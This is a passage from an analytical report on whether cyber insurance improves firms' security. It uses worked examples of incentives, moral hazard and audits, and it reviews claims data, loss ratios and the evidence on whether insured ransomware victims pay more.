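Suppose endpoint monitoring would cost a firm $15,000 a year, and its insurer would take 15% off its $20,000 premium for installing it. The discount would save the firm $3,000, a fifth of the cost. A 25% discount, among the largest that Panda and colleagues describe, would save $5,000. A 15% discount would cover the full cost only if the premium were at least $100,000.

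The firm also gains by having fewer breaches. Suppose it has a 3% chance of a claim each year, the monitoring halves that chance, and the insurer pays an average of $300,000 per claim on top of the firm's $50,000 retention. Each year the firm then saves 1.5% of $50,000, or $750, and the insurer saves 1.5% of $300,000, or $4,500. If the insurer passed on all its savings, the firm would save $5,250 but would still have paid $15,000.

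So discounts would be a weak incentive even if insurers were more generous. Claims are rare enough that preventing half of them saves less than this control costs, at least on the losses the policy covers. Counting damage to the firm's reputation or losses above the policy limit could change the answer, as could a cheaper control. If multi-factor authentication cost the firm $2,000 a year, the $3,000 discount would cover it.

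A refusal to insure works differently, because the firm stands to lose the whole policy. Pain and Romanosky describe an airport that failed to get cover because it lacked multi-factor authentication for remote access, managed its backups poorly and had weak oversight of its suppliers. The effect depends on how badly the firm needs insurance. Some companies buy it because their customers' contracts require it. If such a contract earns the firm $80,000 a year, spending $15,000 to qualify for cover is an easy decision. A firm with no such contract may go without insurance.

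The threat of refusal is also weaker if another insurer will cover the firm. It works best when most insurers require the same controls, which depends on the state of the market. Even then, it gives a firm no reason to do more than the minimum. A firm that gives up on insurance also loses the insurer's alerts and response team, and the firms most likely to be refused are the ones that need them most.

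Insurers can adjust other terms besides offering a discount or refusing cover. Currat and colleagues say that a client with poor control over its suppliers may face a higher retention, a lower limit for some kinds of loss, or no cover for failures at a particular provider. A client that can show good oversight may get broader cover. These terms can matter more than a few thousand dollars off the premium, because they determine how much of a large loss the firm must pay itself.

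### Why it matters what the insurer can see

Insurance weakens a firm's incentive to pay for security when the insurer can't see the firm's controls. Suppose a firm can buy a control for $1,000 a year that reduces its expected losses by $1,500. Without insurance, the firm buys it. If an insurer covers half of every loss and can't tell whether the firm has the control, the control saves the firm only $750, so the firm doesn't buy it. This is called moral hazard, and it doesn't require dishonesty. In general, if an insurer covers a share c of losses and can't see what the client does, the client spends on security until the last dollar prevents 1/(1 − c) dollars of expected loss. That is $2 when half of losses are covered, compared with $1 without insurance.

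If the insurer can see the control, it knows its expected claims will fall by $750 and can cut the premium by that amount. The firm's total gain is then $1,500 again, so it buys the control.

Adverse selection has the same cause. If half of an insurer's applicants have expected claims of $3,000 a year and half have $15,000, but the insurer can't tell them apart, it must charge everyone $9,000, ignoring its other costs. Some of the safer firms will find this a bad deal and leave, which raises the average claim and therefore the price. Ning thinks something like this may be happening in the cyber market, because riskier firms are more likely to apply and insurers don't fully price the difference.

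Connections between firms complicate underwriting, since a break-in at one can lead to a break-in at another. Suppose each of two connected firms can buy either of two controls for $1,000 a year. Control A cuts the buyer's expected losses by $1,500 and its neighbour's by $400. Control B cuts the buyer's by $900 and the neighbour's by $400. The table gives a firm's yearly gain from each control, before the $1,000 cost, if an insurer passes on all its savings as a discount.

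| | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $1,500 (buys) | $900 (doesn't buy) |
| Half of losses insured, controls hidden | $750 (doesn't buy) | $450 (doesn't buy) |
| Half insured, controls visible, separate insurers | $1,500 (buys) | $900 (doesn't buy) |
| Half insured, controls visible, same insurer | $1,700 (buys) | $1,100 (buys) |

When insurers can't see firms' controls, insurance makes both firms less secure than they would be without it, and each also suffers from the other's weaker security. When insurers can see the controls, insurance can bring security back to the level it would have without insurance. It can raise security above that level only if one insurer covers both firms, because only then does the insurer also save money on the neighbour's claims. Control B costs $1,000 and prevents $1,300 of losses across the two firms, so it is worth buying for them together,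 but neither would buy it alone.

Pain and Romanosky describe academic models with a similar result, in which insurers that can assess and monitor their clients well can write contracts that account for how one firm's security affects others. No insurer yet sells such a contract. Clients of different insurers share suppliers and software, and a client can leave at renewal, so an insurer that paid for the benefit to other firms would often be paying for its competitors' savings.

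Liu and Zhu (2022), in *On the Role of Risk Perceptions in Cyber Insurance Contracts*, argue that cover can raise a client's spending on security even when the insurer can't see it. For this to happen, the insurer must be more cautious than the client about losses and more alert to how the client's effort affects them. But it's hard to see why the client would spend more. In their model, the client still pays the full cost of its security and bears only part of its losses, and its premium doesn't depend on what it spends. The same conditions produced moral hazard in the example above.

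### Alerts during the policy year

Once the policy starts, the insurer can keep scanning and warn clients about new dangers. Coalition, for instance, runs decoy systems around the world to learn criminals' methods, and it sends alerts about flaws that attackers are already using. In March 2024, insurers told clients about a flaw in Citrix software and how to patch it.

Alerts are faster than every other step in the process. An insurer that adds a question to its application form has to wait for each client's renewal, up to a year away, but it can send an alert the same day. A small firm may also not know that a flaw in the news affects its own equipment, and the insurer can use an alert to tell it.

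An insurer's alert helps only if the client acts on it. Public figures on how many clients do, and how soon, are hard to find, and without them nobody can tell how much alerts help. Suppose 40 of an insurer's clients run a vulnerable program. If 30 read the alert and 15 install the patch before attackers reach them, the alert has helped at most 15 firms, and some of those would have patched anyway. A warning about a flaw already under attack also comes too late for the first victims.

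Firms will probably respond unevenly. In a 2024 report by the insurer QBE, which Pain and Romanosky cite, 32.5% of respondents did not know of any free risk management services in their cyber policy. A firm unaware of these services might still open an email about an urgent flaw, but it is unlikely to ask for help fixing it. Some clients distrust the security companies that insurers recommend, and others worry that what they reveal will raise next year's premium. Many small firms have nobody who can do the work.

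Insurers have tried to deal with the last problem. Coalition has a support centre that guides clients through repairs. The Swiss insurer Helvetia introduces small firms to a company that spends two days probing their systems from the outside and recommends fixes. But the client pays for the test and must arrange the repairs.

Some insurers also lower the retention for clients who use their security services. The reward is well timed because it comes when the client has been attacked and needs the money, but the incentive is small. For a firm with a 3% yearly chance of a claim, cutting the retention from $50,000 to $25,000 is worth $750 a year on average.

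### Renewal

The focus group suggests that insurers often fail to hold firms to account at renewal for a year of neglected security. Participants said that insurers gathered little or no information about clients during the year. Clients had to report buying another company, but usually only if the purchase was large, for example above 15% of their revenue. An underwriter gave the example of a university that buys a small payment processor. The university's risk would change dramatically, but the purchase might be too small to report.

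At renewal, brokers sometimes submitted applications from large clients that covered only whether the business had changed and whether it had made a claim. One underwriter argued that a client who had improved nothing in 12 months should pay more, because attackers would have improved. A colleague objected that no insurer could sustain the increase. The first underwriter agreed that if they raised the price by 5% or 10%, a competitor would offer last year's price and take the client.

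That exchange came before AI cut the cost of attacks, and the underwriter's argument is stronger now. But the obstacle was competition, and AI does not remove it. Schneier's *On Cybersecurity Insurance* quotes a research paper which says that competition causes "a race-to-the-bottom in risk assessment standards" and keeps security procedures out of contracts. Insurers make the same complaint. AXA XL's *The Cyber Insurance Conundrum* describes an imaginary online retailer that buys a higher limit because cover is cheap and then puts off multi-factor authentication. AXA XL would like its competitors to be stricter, so the complaint is partly self-interested, but it matches what the underwriters told researchers in private.

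One focus group of twelve people can't show how common any of this is, but their account is easier to believe because they were describing weaknesses in their own trade for a study an insurer had paid for.

### When a claim exposes a false answer

After a breach, the response team finds out how the intruder got in, and the insurer's claims staff can compare its findings with the firm's application form. If the firm claimed to have multi-factor authentication and the intruder logged in with only a stolen password, the insurer may refuse to pay.

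Panda and colleagues cite an insurer that refused a claim because patches for the client's systems "were no longer even available, much less implemented", although the client had reported otherwise on its application form. They didn't examine whether the refusal was lawful. An earlier study they cite found that few policies excluded losses on the grounds that the client had failed to follow particular security procedures, while most excluded dishonest acts. So an insurer's case for refusing a claim may depend less on how weak the client's security was than on whether the client misdescribed it.

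Panda and colleagues built a model of this final check. A firm either has or hasn't paid for extra security, and the insurer can't tell which. The firm decides whether to claim a discount for it. If a breach follows, the insurer decides whether to pay the claim at once or pay for an audit first. An audit always reveals whether the firm lied, and if it did, the insurer pays nothing.

Suppose a firm lies to get the $3,000 discount and has a 3% chance of a $300,000 claim. If the insurer audited every claim, the firm would lose that payout, so lying would cost it $9,000 a year on average. If the insurer audits a share α of claims, the expected cost is α × $9,000, which exceeds the discount only when the insurer audits more than a third of claims. Fewer audits would deter a firm that feared a ruinous loss more than these averages suggest.

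If an audit costs an insurer $15,000 and catching a liar saves it $300,000, auditing pays when more than 5% of the breached firms that claimed the discount were lying. But if audits deter nearly everyone, fewer than 5% will lie, and the insurer will save money by not auditing. Firms would then have a reason to lie again. The insurer can avoid this by auditing some claims at random, often enough to keep lying unprofitable. Using figures from 26 pricing schemes filed in California, Panda and colleagues found that insurers generally did better with the strategies from their model than with simple rules of thumb.

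In the model, raising the discount from 15% to 25% also raises the reward for lying to $5,000, and the insurer must then audit more than half of all claims to deter it. A discount large enough to change what firms buy also tempts them to lie on the form, unless the insurer can check their answers first.

It is doubtful how well this deters real firms. The model treats careless and fraudulent firms alike, but a manager who reports multi-factor authentication without knowing that one forgotten server lacks it isn't weighing the odds of an audit. The model also takes the firm's security as given, so it explains when firms will report their controls honestly but not when they will buy them. Nor can the insurer use an audit to penalise a firm that truthfully reported a training programme that doesn't work.

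Insurers also appear to rarely refuse claims over false answers. The broker Willis Towers Watson analysed 4,650 cyber claims from more than 90 countries and found that 92% of the losses clients reported fell within their cover, though brokers benefit from showing that policies pay out. The remaining 8% includes losses the policies never covered, so false answers probably account for only part of it.

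## Whether insurers' requirements reduce losses

An insurer's requirement makes a firm safer only if it leads the firm to adopt a control it would otherwise have lacked, and that control prevents or limits a breach. Suppose an insurer demands a control that cuts the chance of a breach by 30%. If a fifth of its clients adopt the control because of the demand and the rest already had it, breaches among all its clients fall by roughly 6%.

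Surveys of buyers give some idea of how many firms adopt controls to satisfy their insurers. Studies that match controls to claims give some evidence of how well the controls work. Insurers' own results depend on both adoption and effectiveness, but also on prices, luck and which clients they choose.

### What buyers say they spent

Sophos' *Cyber Insurance and Cyber Defenses 2024* (2024) reports a research firm's survey of 5,000 IT and security managers in 14 countries, at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees. Among the 4,498 whose organisations had cover, 97% said they had improved their defences to get a better deal from insurers, and 63% called the investment major. Of those who had invested, 76% said the spending had got them cover they could not have had otherwise, and 67% said it had lowered their price. Pain and Romanosky wrongly describe the 76% as the share of companies that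 spent more in order to apply.

Only organisations with insurance answered these questions, so the survey leaves out any that spent money on defences and were still refused cover. More than a third of the buyers said they bought cover partly because they had been attacked, and an attack would have prompted many of them to spend more on defences anyway. Of the 4,370 that invested, all but 19 said it had helped their insurance position, but managers have an incentive to justify money they have just spent.

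Sophos and Delinea, whose surveys are cited above, both sell security products. In a third survey, for the insurer At-Bay, more than 70% of respondents said they had raised their security spending in the past year. All three surveys measure purchases rather than breaches.

Businesses can spend more on security without becoming safer. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) claims that businesses are twice as likely to suffer an incident as they were five years ago, despite record spending on security. Coalition was promoting its own mix of insurance and monitoring, and incidents can double while defences improve if attacks grow faster. Even so, Coalition's claim makes it hard for the company to treat higher spending as proof of success.

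Researchers with no commercial stake got less favourable answers. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) was funded by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and drew on interviews and workshops with people in government, insurance and other businesses. Interviewees consistently said that the benefits of insurance for security had "yet to fully materialise". Most insurers had used neither discounts nor security obligations to change clients' behaviour, partly because they were competing hard for customers.

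Those interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, as ransomware losses were starting to push insurers to demand more. Sophos surveyed managers in early 2024, so each account may be accurate for its period.

### Matching controls to claims

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan in 2023, examines which security controls go with fewer claims. It matches clients' security questionnaires to US claims from November 2020 to November 2021, and also counts incidents that clients reported but that caused no insured loss. For each control, it divides the share of organisations without the control that had a claim or incident by the share of organisations with it that did. A ratio of 2 means that organisations without the control were twice as likely to have a claim or incident.

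| Control | Ratio | Organisations that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on all systems | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central control of administrator rights on PCs | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

If these ratios measured the controls' effects, an insurer could reduce claims most by requiring central control of administrator rights. About two-thirds of the organisations lacked it. If they all adopted it, and their risk fell to that of the others, claims would fall by more than half. By the same calculation, claims would fall by nearly half if every organisation adopted the seven-day target for fixing high-severity flaws, which three-quarters lacked. Enforced settings have a much higher ratio, but only 4% of organisations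 lacked them, so requiring them would cut claims by only about 15%.

The highest ratio is also the least reliable. Marsh's *Using cybersecurity analytics to prioritize cybersecurity investments* draws on hundreds of questionnaires. If there were 500, only 20 organisations would have lacked enforced settings. If 6 of those 20 and 26 of the other 480 had a claim, the ratio would be about 5.5. With two fewer claims among the 20, it would be 3.7.

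The main problem is that careful firms adopt controls and also avoid breaches in other ways. A larger sample would not solve this. Suppose 1,000 careful firms each have a 1% chance of a claim and 1,000 careless firms each have a 4% chance. If 90% of the careful firms and 30% of the careless ones buy a control that does nothing, the expected claim rate would be about 1.8% among firms with the control and 3.6% among those without it.

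| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the control | 900 | 300 | 9 + 12 = 21 | 1.75% |
| Lack the control | 100 | 700 | 1 + 28 = 29 | 3.63% |

The useless control has a ratio of 2.07, close to Marsh McLennan's figures for endpoint security and patching. Its analysts looked at each control without accounting for the organisation's other controls, and warned that the ratios could not be combined because firms with one control tend to have others.

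Some of the results look like signs of this problem. A target for patching high-severity flaws had a higher ratio than a target for patching critical ones, although critical flaws are more dangerous. One explanation is that almost any firm fixes the worst flaws quickly, but only a well-run one is also quick with the rest, so meeting the high-severity target is a better sign of a well-run firm. Multi-factor authentication for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, meaning slightly more claims among organisations that required it. The control is unlikely to have caused breaches. Perhaps the organisations that required it were larger or more attractive to criminals. Those requiring it for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data did better, with a ratio of 1.44, or about 31% fewer claims than those without these controls.

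Marsh McLennan repeated the exercise in 2025 with thousands of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Multi-factor authentication had become so common that having it no longer distinguished safer firms from others, though its quality still did. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that firms with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication were 9% less likely to suffer a breach than firms with weaker versions. Each extra 25% of laptops and workstations with endpoint monitoring was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, a firm that monitors every machine is about 34% less likely to suffer a breach than one that monitors none.

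A rise in risk as firms leave more machines unmonitored is better evidence than a plain comparison of firms with and without monitoring, because one would expect that pattern if monitoring worked. But careful firms probably also monitor more of their machines, so their lower risk may partly reflect other precautions.

The same study found that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. This is a useful check on the other figures, because rehearsing does nothing to keep an intruder out. Marsh thinks that planning leads firms to improve their other controls. But firms that rehearse may equally have been more careful already, in which case some of the benefit credited to other controls may also be due to the kind of firm that buys them. Rehearsing may still cause part of the 13% reduction, since a practised team might catch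 an intruder before the damage becomes serious.

Marsh earns money from advising clients on security and arranging their insurance, so it benefits when firms believe that security controls work. However, it did publish unfavourable results for multi-factor authentication, which insurers had been urging everyone to adopt.

A broader review, Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2023), points in a similar direction. It compared academic studies and industry reports on how well controls work. Reducing the number of systems exposed to the internet consistently ranked first, and patching quickly ranked second. Outsiders can measure both with a scan, which probably makes them easier to study than controls such as tested backups. Woods and Seymour both had posts at Coalition, which scans its clients for these weaknesses. The ranking is also subject to the flaws of the studies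 behind it, although agreement among studies with different data makes chance a less likely explanation.

All of this evidence concerns past attacks, and a seven-day patching target protects a firm less now that attackers can use AI to build exploits within hours.

### Claims from certified organisations

Cyber Essentials is the British certification scheme for basic protections. In a speech on its tenth anniversary, published as the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without a certificate. The government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page instead reports 92% fewer claims from organisations with the controls in place.

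An effect that large would mean 2 claims instead of 25. If the controls halved a firm's risk, they would explain the fall from 25 to 12.5. Differences between the organisations, such as their size, their industry or how careful they are in general, would have to explain the remaining fall to 2.

Such differences can be large. Among Coalition's clients in 2025, 1.21% of those with revenue below $25 million made a claim, compared with 5.72% of those above $100 million. If every certified organisation were in the smaller group and every uncertified one in the larger, the certified ones would make 79% fewer claims even if certification had no effect. In practice the groups would overlap, and certified organisations might be the larger ones, in which case the raw figure would understate the benefit. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing the size and industry of the firms in each group,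 and how much cover they had.

Certified organisations are also unusual. The Record reported at the time of the anniversary that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, held a certificate. Some had to certify to satisfy a customer, but many others must have chosen to, and organisations that volunteer for a security check probably already took security more seriously.

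The UK government also published an evaluation of the scheme, based on a survey of 606 current and former users, 33 interviews, three case studies and a comparison survey. The comparison is an improvement on asking users alone, but survey answers depend on what managers know and remember about their security, and they cannot show whether the organisations differed before some of them certified. A better study would follow organisations from before certification to after it, alongside similar ones that never certified.

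### What insurers' own claims show

Claims from all of an insurer's clients are better evidence of whether those clients are losing less. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) summarises Coalition's results for 2025, from more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries.

| Type of claim | Claims per 100 policies | Change on 2024 | Average claim | Change on 2024 |
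|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 0.47 | +15% | $27,000 | −28% |
| Fraudulent money transfer | 0.42 | −18% | $141,000 | −14% |
| Ransomware | 0.32 | about the same | $262,000 | −19% |
| All claims | 1.54 | +3% | $116,000 | −19% |

The most important figure is the loss per policy, which is claim frequency multiplied by the average claim. It fell roughly 17%, from about $2,140 to about $1,790 in 2025. Coalition attributes the fall to better security among its clients and faster responses to attacks.

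The average claim fell for every type of attack in the table, so the growing share of cheap email claims can't explain all of the fall. A change in Coalition's clients might explain some of it. The average fell by 7% for its largest clients and 15% for its smallest, but 19% overall. Either it fell even more for medium-sized clients, or Coalition gained a greater share of small clients, whose claims tend to be cheaper.

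Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from the controls that Coalition requires. Coalition recovered $21.8 million in stolen money for its clients in 2025, and more victims refused to pay ransoms. Both reduce losses after a break-in and could help even firms with poor defences. The 2025 average may also rise as lawsuits finish. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) reports that, according to the rating agency AM Best, US claims are shifting towards legal disputes that take longer to settle.

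Chubb, a second large insurer, had a different experience. Its *2026 Cyber Claims Report* says that US claims became much less frequent between 2020 and 2022 for clients of every size, which it attributes to better security. Insurers began to insist on controls in the same period, which may explain some of the fall. But the fall could also have other causes, such as higher retentions, which keep small losses out of the claims data. Since 2022 claims have become more frequent among Chubb's small and large clients, though not its medium-sized ones. Large clients' claims have also become far more expensive, partly because business interruptions and lawsuits over breaches and privacy now cost more.

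Chubb's claims have risen since 2022, so any further safety gains from insurers' requirements have been too small to offset whatever was pushing claims up. The requirements could have prevented a larger rise, but Chubb's figures cannot show this because there is no record of how the same clients would have fared without them.

### The argument from loss ratios

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, compare the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups by loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims. The best quartile consistently had loss ratios more than 20% below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quartiles was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 points in 2020, when ransomware surged. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such differences, so choosing clients carefully, demanding controls and helping clients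 reduce their risk must also matter.

The lead author works for a company that sells insurance for AI systems, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers. The argument is still worth considering, because the 50-point gap is large and the figures come from regulators.

Some of the gap would exist even if all 20 insurers were equally good. Twenty insurers identical to the one in the earlier example, each with 1,000 policies, $20 million in premiums and an average of 30 claims a year at $300,000 each, would all expect a loss ratio of 45%. If claims occurred independently, luck alone would typically give the best five loss ratios about 20 points lower than the worst five. The largest real insurers have many more policies, which reduces the effect of luck, although a few very large claims can still sharply raise a year's loss ratio.

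The wider gap between insurers' loss ratios in 2020 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a general rise in claims could also have widened it. Suppose the best insurers had a loss ratio of 25% in 2019 and the worst 78%, a gap of 53 points. If a wave of ransomware raised every insurer's claims by 40%, the ratios would become 35% and 109%, a gap of 74 points. The gap would grow as much as the real one did, even if the best insurers protected their clients no better than before.

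Price also matters, because a loss ratio falls whenever premiums rise. An insurer that pays $9 million in claims has a loss ratio of 45% if it collects $20 million in premiums and 30% if it collects $30 million. AM Best found that the US market's ratio rose to 53% in 2025 as prices kept falling. The spread between insurers narrowed after 2020, which Trout and colleagues attribute to higher premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that US cyber loss ratios have generally been on target outside the surge of 2020 and 2021. But an insurer can hit its target by charging enough, even if its clients are breached often.

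The biggest problem for the argument is that an insurer can lower its loss ratio by choosing safer clients, without making anyone safer. Suppose 2,000 firms have 60 claims a year, and two insurers charge the same prices. One insurer scans applicants thoroughly and takes the safer 1,000, which have 15 claims. The other takes the rest, which have 45. Their loss ratios are 22.5% and 67.5%, but the total number of claims is still 60.

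Trout and colleagues attribute the gap partly to client selection, not only to prevention. They also cite an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that better selection could cut insurers' loss ratios by 16%. Loss ratios also depend on the kind of business an insurer writes. Insurance Business' *The era of cyber insurance repricing has closed* reports that 15 insurers' 2024 ratios ran from the low teens to the mid-70s, and that policies for large companies behave very differently from packaged cover for small ones. Corvus Insurance linked its 36% loss ratio to the security advice it gives clients all year, but it could have reached the same figure by turning risky firms away.

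Selection by insurers could reduce losses indirectly if rejected firms improve their security to qualify. The loss ratios don't show whether that happens, because they cover only insured firms.

Trout and colleagues also report that losses of insured German businesses rose by around 70% over four years, compared with 250% for the economy as a whole. This is closer to the right comparison because it looks at changes over time and not only at levels. But the figures come from a report by Allianz, an insurer, and policy limits may hold down the insured total even when clients' actual losses keep growing. Firms that were already improving their security may also have been more likely to buy cover.

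### What a fair test would need

Published studies with a credible comparison group are hard to find. Ning's study of a US broker's clients comes closest. It found no sign of moral hazard, but it did not test whether a particular requirement prevented breaches.

Insurers could run such a test themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) notes that they are among the few organisations able to see how controls affect outcomes, because they hold the claims. The cleanest method would be to offer randomly chosen clients an extra protection, such as free endpoint monitoring, and compare their claims with those of other clients. Random choice spreads careful and careless firms evenly between the two groups.

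The test would need many clients because claims are rare. At Coalition's claim rate of 1.54%, an insurer would need about 3,000 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, within a year, a control that halved claims. Detecting a control that cut claims by a quarter would take about 14,000 in each group. A study of a few hundred firms could easily miss either effect, but an insurer with 100,000 clients has enough to detect both.

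An insurer that didn't want to withhold protection from anyone could test a control by requiring it of each client at renewal, starting in January. Clients that renew in January would have to comply 11 months before those that renew in December, and a firm's renewal date probably has little to do with how careful it is. Researchers could use the difference-in-differences method described earlier to compare the two groups' claims during that year with their claims the year before. If some clients installed the control before their renewal, the test would understate its effect.

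Either test would need records that insurers don't always keep. Researchers would have to know when each client adopted the control, not just whether the client reported having it at renewal. They would also need data on incidents too small to exceed the retention, since a control might turn large losses into small ones that nobody claims for.

The hardest records to get would be those of firms that refuse the requirement and leave, or that the insurer rejects. If the riskiest clients leave, claims fall even if the control is useless. Major insurers have pooled claims data since 2021 through a partnership called CyberAcuView, which could help track firms that move between its members, but not those that go without insurance. Breach reports to regulators could fill part of that gap. MacColl and colleagues recommended in 2021 that the British government give insurers access to anonymised breach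 reports, but researchers would need some way to match the reports to individual firms to test a requirement with them.

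## How insurance affects ransom payments

Ning found no sign that firms take less care once they are insured, but their cover could make other organisations less safe. If an insurer reimburses ransoms, its clients may pay more often or pay larger sums, and criminals can use the money to attack anyone, including firms with no insurance. This is third-party moral hazard, in which the client acts differently because someone else bears the cost, and people outside the contract are harmed.

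The worry that ransom payments encourage more attacks comes partly from evidence on kidnappings. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) cites data on terrorist kidnappings in which concessions led to substantially more kidnappings later. The comparison is imperfect because a firm can back up its data, and a kidnapped person's family has no equivalent. But paying a ransom still rewards the attacker, even if an insurer supplies the money. For that reason, Galinkin (2021) argues in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* that insurance does not reduce ransomware overall, even when it helps the victim.

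### What insured victims pay

The most direct evidence comes from the Netherlands. *Ransomware Economics* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) covers 481 successful attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2022, using Dutch police files and the records of an incident response company. For 382 of these attacks, the data include both whether the victim had insurance and whether it paid the ransom.

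| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 75 | 307 |
| Share that paid | 44% | 24% |
| Average payment | €708,000 | €133,000 |
| Average income to criminals per victim | €312,000 | €32,000 |

Insured organisations were a fifth of these victims but paid 70% of the money.

Insured victims may have paid more because they were bigger or lost more data. Meurs and colleagues therefore modelled whether a victim pays separately from how much, and accounted for revenue, backups, data theft, the year and the source of the record. Insured victims who paid still paid about 2.8 times as much as comparable uninsured ones. That estimate rests on only 33 insured payers, and its standard error implies a range of 1.6 to 4.9 times. Insurance made no detectable difference to whether a victim paid, but insured victims' odds of paying could have been anywhere from a third of the others' to almost double.

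The model may also understate how much insurance affects whether victims pay. Victims in the response company's files paid in 52% of cases, compared with 21% of those known only to the police. Insurers often send their clients to such companies. If these companies make payment more likely by helping to arrange it, a model that holds their involvement constant will miss that part of insurance's effect. But organisations probably call for help when an attack is severe, so the response companies may not cause the payments at all. The true effect of insurance on the chance of paying could be anywhere from zero to the 20-point gap in the table.

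There are several possible reasons for the larger ransoms. Victims may bargain less hard when an insurer is paying, or may be able to pay a sum they couldn't otherwise afford. Some ransomware groups also search a victim's files for its insurance policy to work out how much to ask for. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) found that insured victims received smaller discounts from the criminals, which fits all three explanations. Organisations that depend heavily on their computers may also be more likely to buy cover, and might have paid more anyway. The 2025 paper uses the same 481 incidents, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier result.

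### Why cover may not make firms likelier to pay

Most policies that cover a ransom also cover lost business during an outage. Suppose criminals demand $300,000 from a firm that would lose $400,000 by refusing and rebuilding. Without insurance, the firm saves $100,000 by paying. If a policy covers both kinds of loss above a $50,000 retention, the firm loses $50,000 either way and has no financial reason to prefer paying. Meurs and colleagues give this as one explanation of why insurance didn't change how often victims paid.

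The insurer in this example would prefer the firm to pay, because that saves the insurer $100,000. Meurs and colleagues argued in 2023 that insurers may have little incentive to minimise ransoms, since paying is often the cheapest option in the short term. An insurer with many clients has some reason to look further ahead, because the criminals may attack another of them next, but it would bear only a small part of that harm. A policy could change the firm's preference by making the firm pay a share of any ransom. If the firm had to pay 20% of the ransom above the retention, paying would cost it $100,000 and refusing would still cost it $50,000.

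### How victims and insurers decide

Connolly and Borrion, whose work Meurs and colleagues cite, interviewed 41 British ransomware victims. Eight had paid, mostly to avoid bankruptcy. Victims tended to ask first whether they could afford the ransom and then whether paying was better than other ways of recovering. Insurance bears on both questions because it provides money as well as experts who may find another way to recover the data.

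An insurer may assess whether the client can restore its systems, hire a company to respond to the attack and help negotiate the ransom. Lawyers are also involved, because paying a group under sanctions can be illegal and a theft of personal data may trigger a duty to notify people. In October 2020 the US Treasury warned insurers about paying ransoms to sanctioned groups.

Much of the criticism of insurers dates from this period. MacColl and colleagues quoted a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said in January 2021 that insurers were funding organised crime. Their report that year concluded that ransom payments gave criminals a motive and the means to expand. They also noted that ransomware losses had become unsustainable for insurers. They recommended that policies require clients to tell the authorities before paying and that the government urgently review whether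 to ban payments, but they did not propose that insurers stop covering ransoms.

### Why more victims now refuse

Coalition reports that 86% of its policyholders hit by ransomware in 2025 refused to pay, a record for the company. It credits better recovery procedures and specialist negotiators. Coalition sells both insurance and response services, and there is no comparable figure for uninsured firms. Still, the rate is well above the 56% of insured Dutch victims who refused between 2019 and 2022, and marketing is unlikely to explain the difference.

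Better backups could explain much of it. In the Dutch data, the share of victims who paid depended heavily on whether their backups worked:

| State of the backups | Share that paid |
|---|---|
| Fully recoverable | 11% |
| Partly recoverable | 28% |
| None | 27% |
| Existed but unusable | 58% |

Victims with unusable backups may have paid most often because firms with valuable data are more likely to make backups. The table also shows why an insurer should ask whether a firm has tested its backups, not only whether it has any.

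ITPro's *Cyber insurance claims are declining* (2024) describes a survey of 500 British IT managers for Databarracks, which sells backup services. Twice as many organisations had recovered from backups as had paid a ransom, whereas in earlier years most had paid. Databarracks' managing director, James Watts, thinks insurance used to encourage payments, but that insurers' stricter requirements have since made firms more resilient. The survey can't separate the effect of those requirements from that of other changes, and Databarracks benefits if people believe that backups work.

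The case for negotiators is weaker. Meurs and colleagues found that response firms made a discount more likely but not larger. In 237 published negotiations they also analysed, no victim who exchanged ten or fewer messages with the criminals paid, while 45% of those who exchanged more than 100 did. Victims who intend to pay have more to discuss, so the messages may not have caused the payments. But in the police and response-company records, longer negotiations were less likely to end in payment, perhaps because some victims were stalling while they restored their systems.

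Backups can't undo data theft, and 70% of Coalition's ransomware claims in 2025 involved both theft and encryption. Those claims cost an average of $302,000, twice as much as claims involving encryption alone. Among Dutch victims who paid a ransom, those with a confirmed data theft paid 4.4 times as much as the others, after accounting for the other factors in the model.

Insured firms can refuse to pay more often than uninsured firms and still bring criminals more money, because those that do pay may pay more. Suppose 24 of 100 uninsured victims pay $100,000 each, or $2.4 million in total. If only 14 of 100 insured victims pay, as at the insurer Coalition, but they pay 2.8 times as much, the total is $3.9 million. Criminals would earn less from the insured group only if eight or fewer paid. This example combines Coalition's clients in 2025 with Dutch victims from several years earlier, so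 it illustrates how the two findings fit together but does not estimate what criminals earn today. The average ransom demand on Coalition's clients also rose 47% in 2025, to more than $1 million. If payments had risen by the same proportion, the share of victims who paid would have had to fall by about a third to keep criminals' income per attack the same.

### Britain's planned ban

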